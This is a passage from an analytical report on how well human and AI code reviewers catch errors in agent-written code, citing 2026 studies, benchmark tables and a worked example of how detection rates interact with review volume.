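Reviewers might also relax as they get used to AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

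The rise in approvals and fall in comments don't show that reviewers missed more errors. The agents received updates during those months and may have written better code, which would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, but they still consider habituation the more likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers usually have less to say when they approve a change, so this pattern would appear under either explanation.

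*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approvals but uses the same collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent support. It also finds that half of the reviewers' comments had 11 words or fewer, which makes it hard to judge from the wording how carefully the reviewers read the code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same share as for human-written ones. Both trends could be real if people are reviewing more of the changes but reading each one less closely.

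The result also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets independent review more often than human work does if that developer counts, and less often if not.

None of these studies measured detection rates. A company could measure its own reviewers' detection rate by planting comparable errors in agents' pull requests every few months and recording how many the reviewers find.

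### AI reviewers on bugs that people missed

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI code review catches bugs that people miss. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 bugs from 98 public projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which developers fixed later. AI agents reviewed each original change without being told that it contained a bug. The table shows how often the known bug was among an agent's top five findings.

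| Model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs that reviewers had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is good evidence that AI can catch errors people miss. But every model did worse on those bugs than on the ones reviewers had caught, so errors that are hard for people to find also tend to be hard for AI. The gap also shows how planted errors can produce misleading estimates. Someone who tested Opus 5 only on bugs that reviewers had caught would expect it to miss about 20% of the bugs they hadn't caught, but it missed 36%.

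Yang and colleagues report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and Opus 5 together catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from the researchers' choice of equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, so it isn't a measured detection rate. The 82.1% is the caught half plus 64.2% of the missed half. In a project whose reviewers catch 80% of bugs, the same calculation would give 93%.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The rest could be real bugs, trivial remarks or mistakes, and somebody would have to sort them. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

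The agents' detection also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The models may also have seen the fixes for some public bugs during training, which would inflate their results on public code.

Most of the bugs that agents missed were in files they had opened. Averaged over the leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some trusted the code author's explanation too readily. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what it was supposed to do. Just as people can show automation bias by trusting automated output too much, AI reviewers may accept a confident description of code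 that doesn't work.

### AI reviewers on patches that pass their tests

The changes in CRBugBench date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of them. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers in November 2026 on 90 patches that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-benchVerified. Using stricter tests and a further check of every label, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at several effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering.

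| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

Even the best reviewer accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. The faults in these patches were hard to find, since ordinary tests had already missed them. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the tests is wrong. Reviewing all the passing patches with Opus 5.5 at high effort would lower the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%.

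The true acceptance rates for wrong patches may be lower. An AI model judged that in 32 of the 55 cases, the stricter test checked something that the original issue may not have required. Of the other 23 patches, Opus 5.5 accepted 8 at high effort, or 35%. No human reviewed the same patches, so the study can't compare the models with human reviewers.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model's comments described the fault. A person reading the comments might have stopped the patch, but an automatic gate that uses only the verdict would let it through. Lumivate's quality gate had a similar weakness because it didn't use an AI model's notes on suspected bugs.

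### Why shared blind spots matter

If an AI system makes a mistake because it learned a rule incorrectly, a reviewer based on the same model may apply the same incorrect rule. Models from different companies can share such errors too.

Zietsman planted a bug of this kind in a function that calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel. The function swapped the times for jet aircraft (30 minutes) and piston aircraft (45 minutes). Claude accepted the code in all five attempts and stated that the swapped times were the official rule, while Google's Gemini found the mistake every time. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Four AI reviewers, two of them based on Claude models, missed this error in all 20 attempts.

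By contrast, Claude found five textbook programming bugs in every attempt, so the problem lies more in specialised knowledge than in programming generally. Zietsman used only a few bugs, chosen to test this idea, and describes the results as directional. The results show that shared blind spots exist but not how common they are.

Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong Django patches, and Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27. If their mistakes had been independent, the two models would have accepted about 13 of the same wrong patches, but they accepted 21 of the same ones.

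Because the number of wrong patches is known, these results can also test the two-reviewer estimate. The two models' rejections overlapped on 22 wrong patches, so the formula gives 29 × 27 / 22, or about 36 wrong patches in total. Together they rejected 34, so the estimate implies that they missed about two, but they missed 21. Some of the 21 may be acceptable patches that were mislabeled, but the estimate would be right only if nearly all of them were.

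Running the same reviewer again may add little. Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the patches twice at high effort and never changed its verdict. But with so few patches, the true share of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

Using models from different companies did not help much in CRBugBench either. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0% of the bugs that people had missed. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 53.6%, and combining reviews from three different models, one of them a Claude model, gave 52.8%. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list gave 54.0%, at about a quarter of the cost of either combination. The agent that merged the reviews may have discarded some correct findings, so these results don't reliably show whether the models miss the same bugs.

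Checking code against an outside standard is a more promising remedy. Zietsman argues that an AI reviewer without such a standard can compare the code only with itself, and recommends writing the requirements as tests that a computer can run. These tests would catch the fuel error whatever the reviewer believes about aviation, if the person writing them knows the rule. Running the program can also give evidence independent of the reviewer's beliefs, but agents in CRBugBench spent only about 8% of their turns running code.

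None of these studies compares how well a model finds the same faults in its own code, in another model's code and in code written by people. That comparison would show how many more faults a team misses when the same model writes and reviews the code.

### More items and less checking

Suppose reviewers check 100 items, 20% of which contain an error, and detect 70% of the errors. They miss 6 of the 20 errors. If AI doubles the number of items to 200 at the same error rate, and the reviewers, now short of time, detect only 50% of the errors, they miss 20 of 40.

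| Items | Errors present | Detection rate | Errors escaped | Wrong share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 70% | 6 | 7% |
| 200 | 40 | 70% | 12 | 7% |
| 100 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 11% |
| 200 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 11% |

The number of missed errors more than triples, while the share of accepted items that are wrong rises only from 7% to 11%. A company that tracks only the share could overlook most of the increase. To keep missed errors at six, reviewers would have to catch 85% of the errors while reviewing twice as much work.

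Only the increase in volume was measured directly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The 20% error rate and the 70% detection rate are assumptions, as is the premise that the error rate stays the same when AI writes more of the work. The detection rate may be too high, because developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues found 50% of the planted faults, and the medical reviewers found about 30%.

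The fall from 70% to 50% is the least certain part of the estimate. The reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed wrote fewer comments, but nobody knows whether they missed more errors. The longer reviews in firms that adopted agents don't settle the question either.

If an AI reviewer found 64.2% of the errors that people missed, as Opus 5 did in public projects, only about 7 of the 20 would still escape. This assumes that someone identifies the correct findings and acts on them, and that people keep searching for errors themselves. If people instead rely on the AI's comments and find no more errors in total than they would have alone, as happened with GPT-4, all 20 would still escape.
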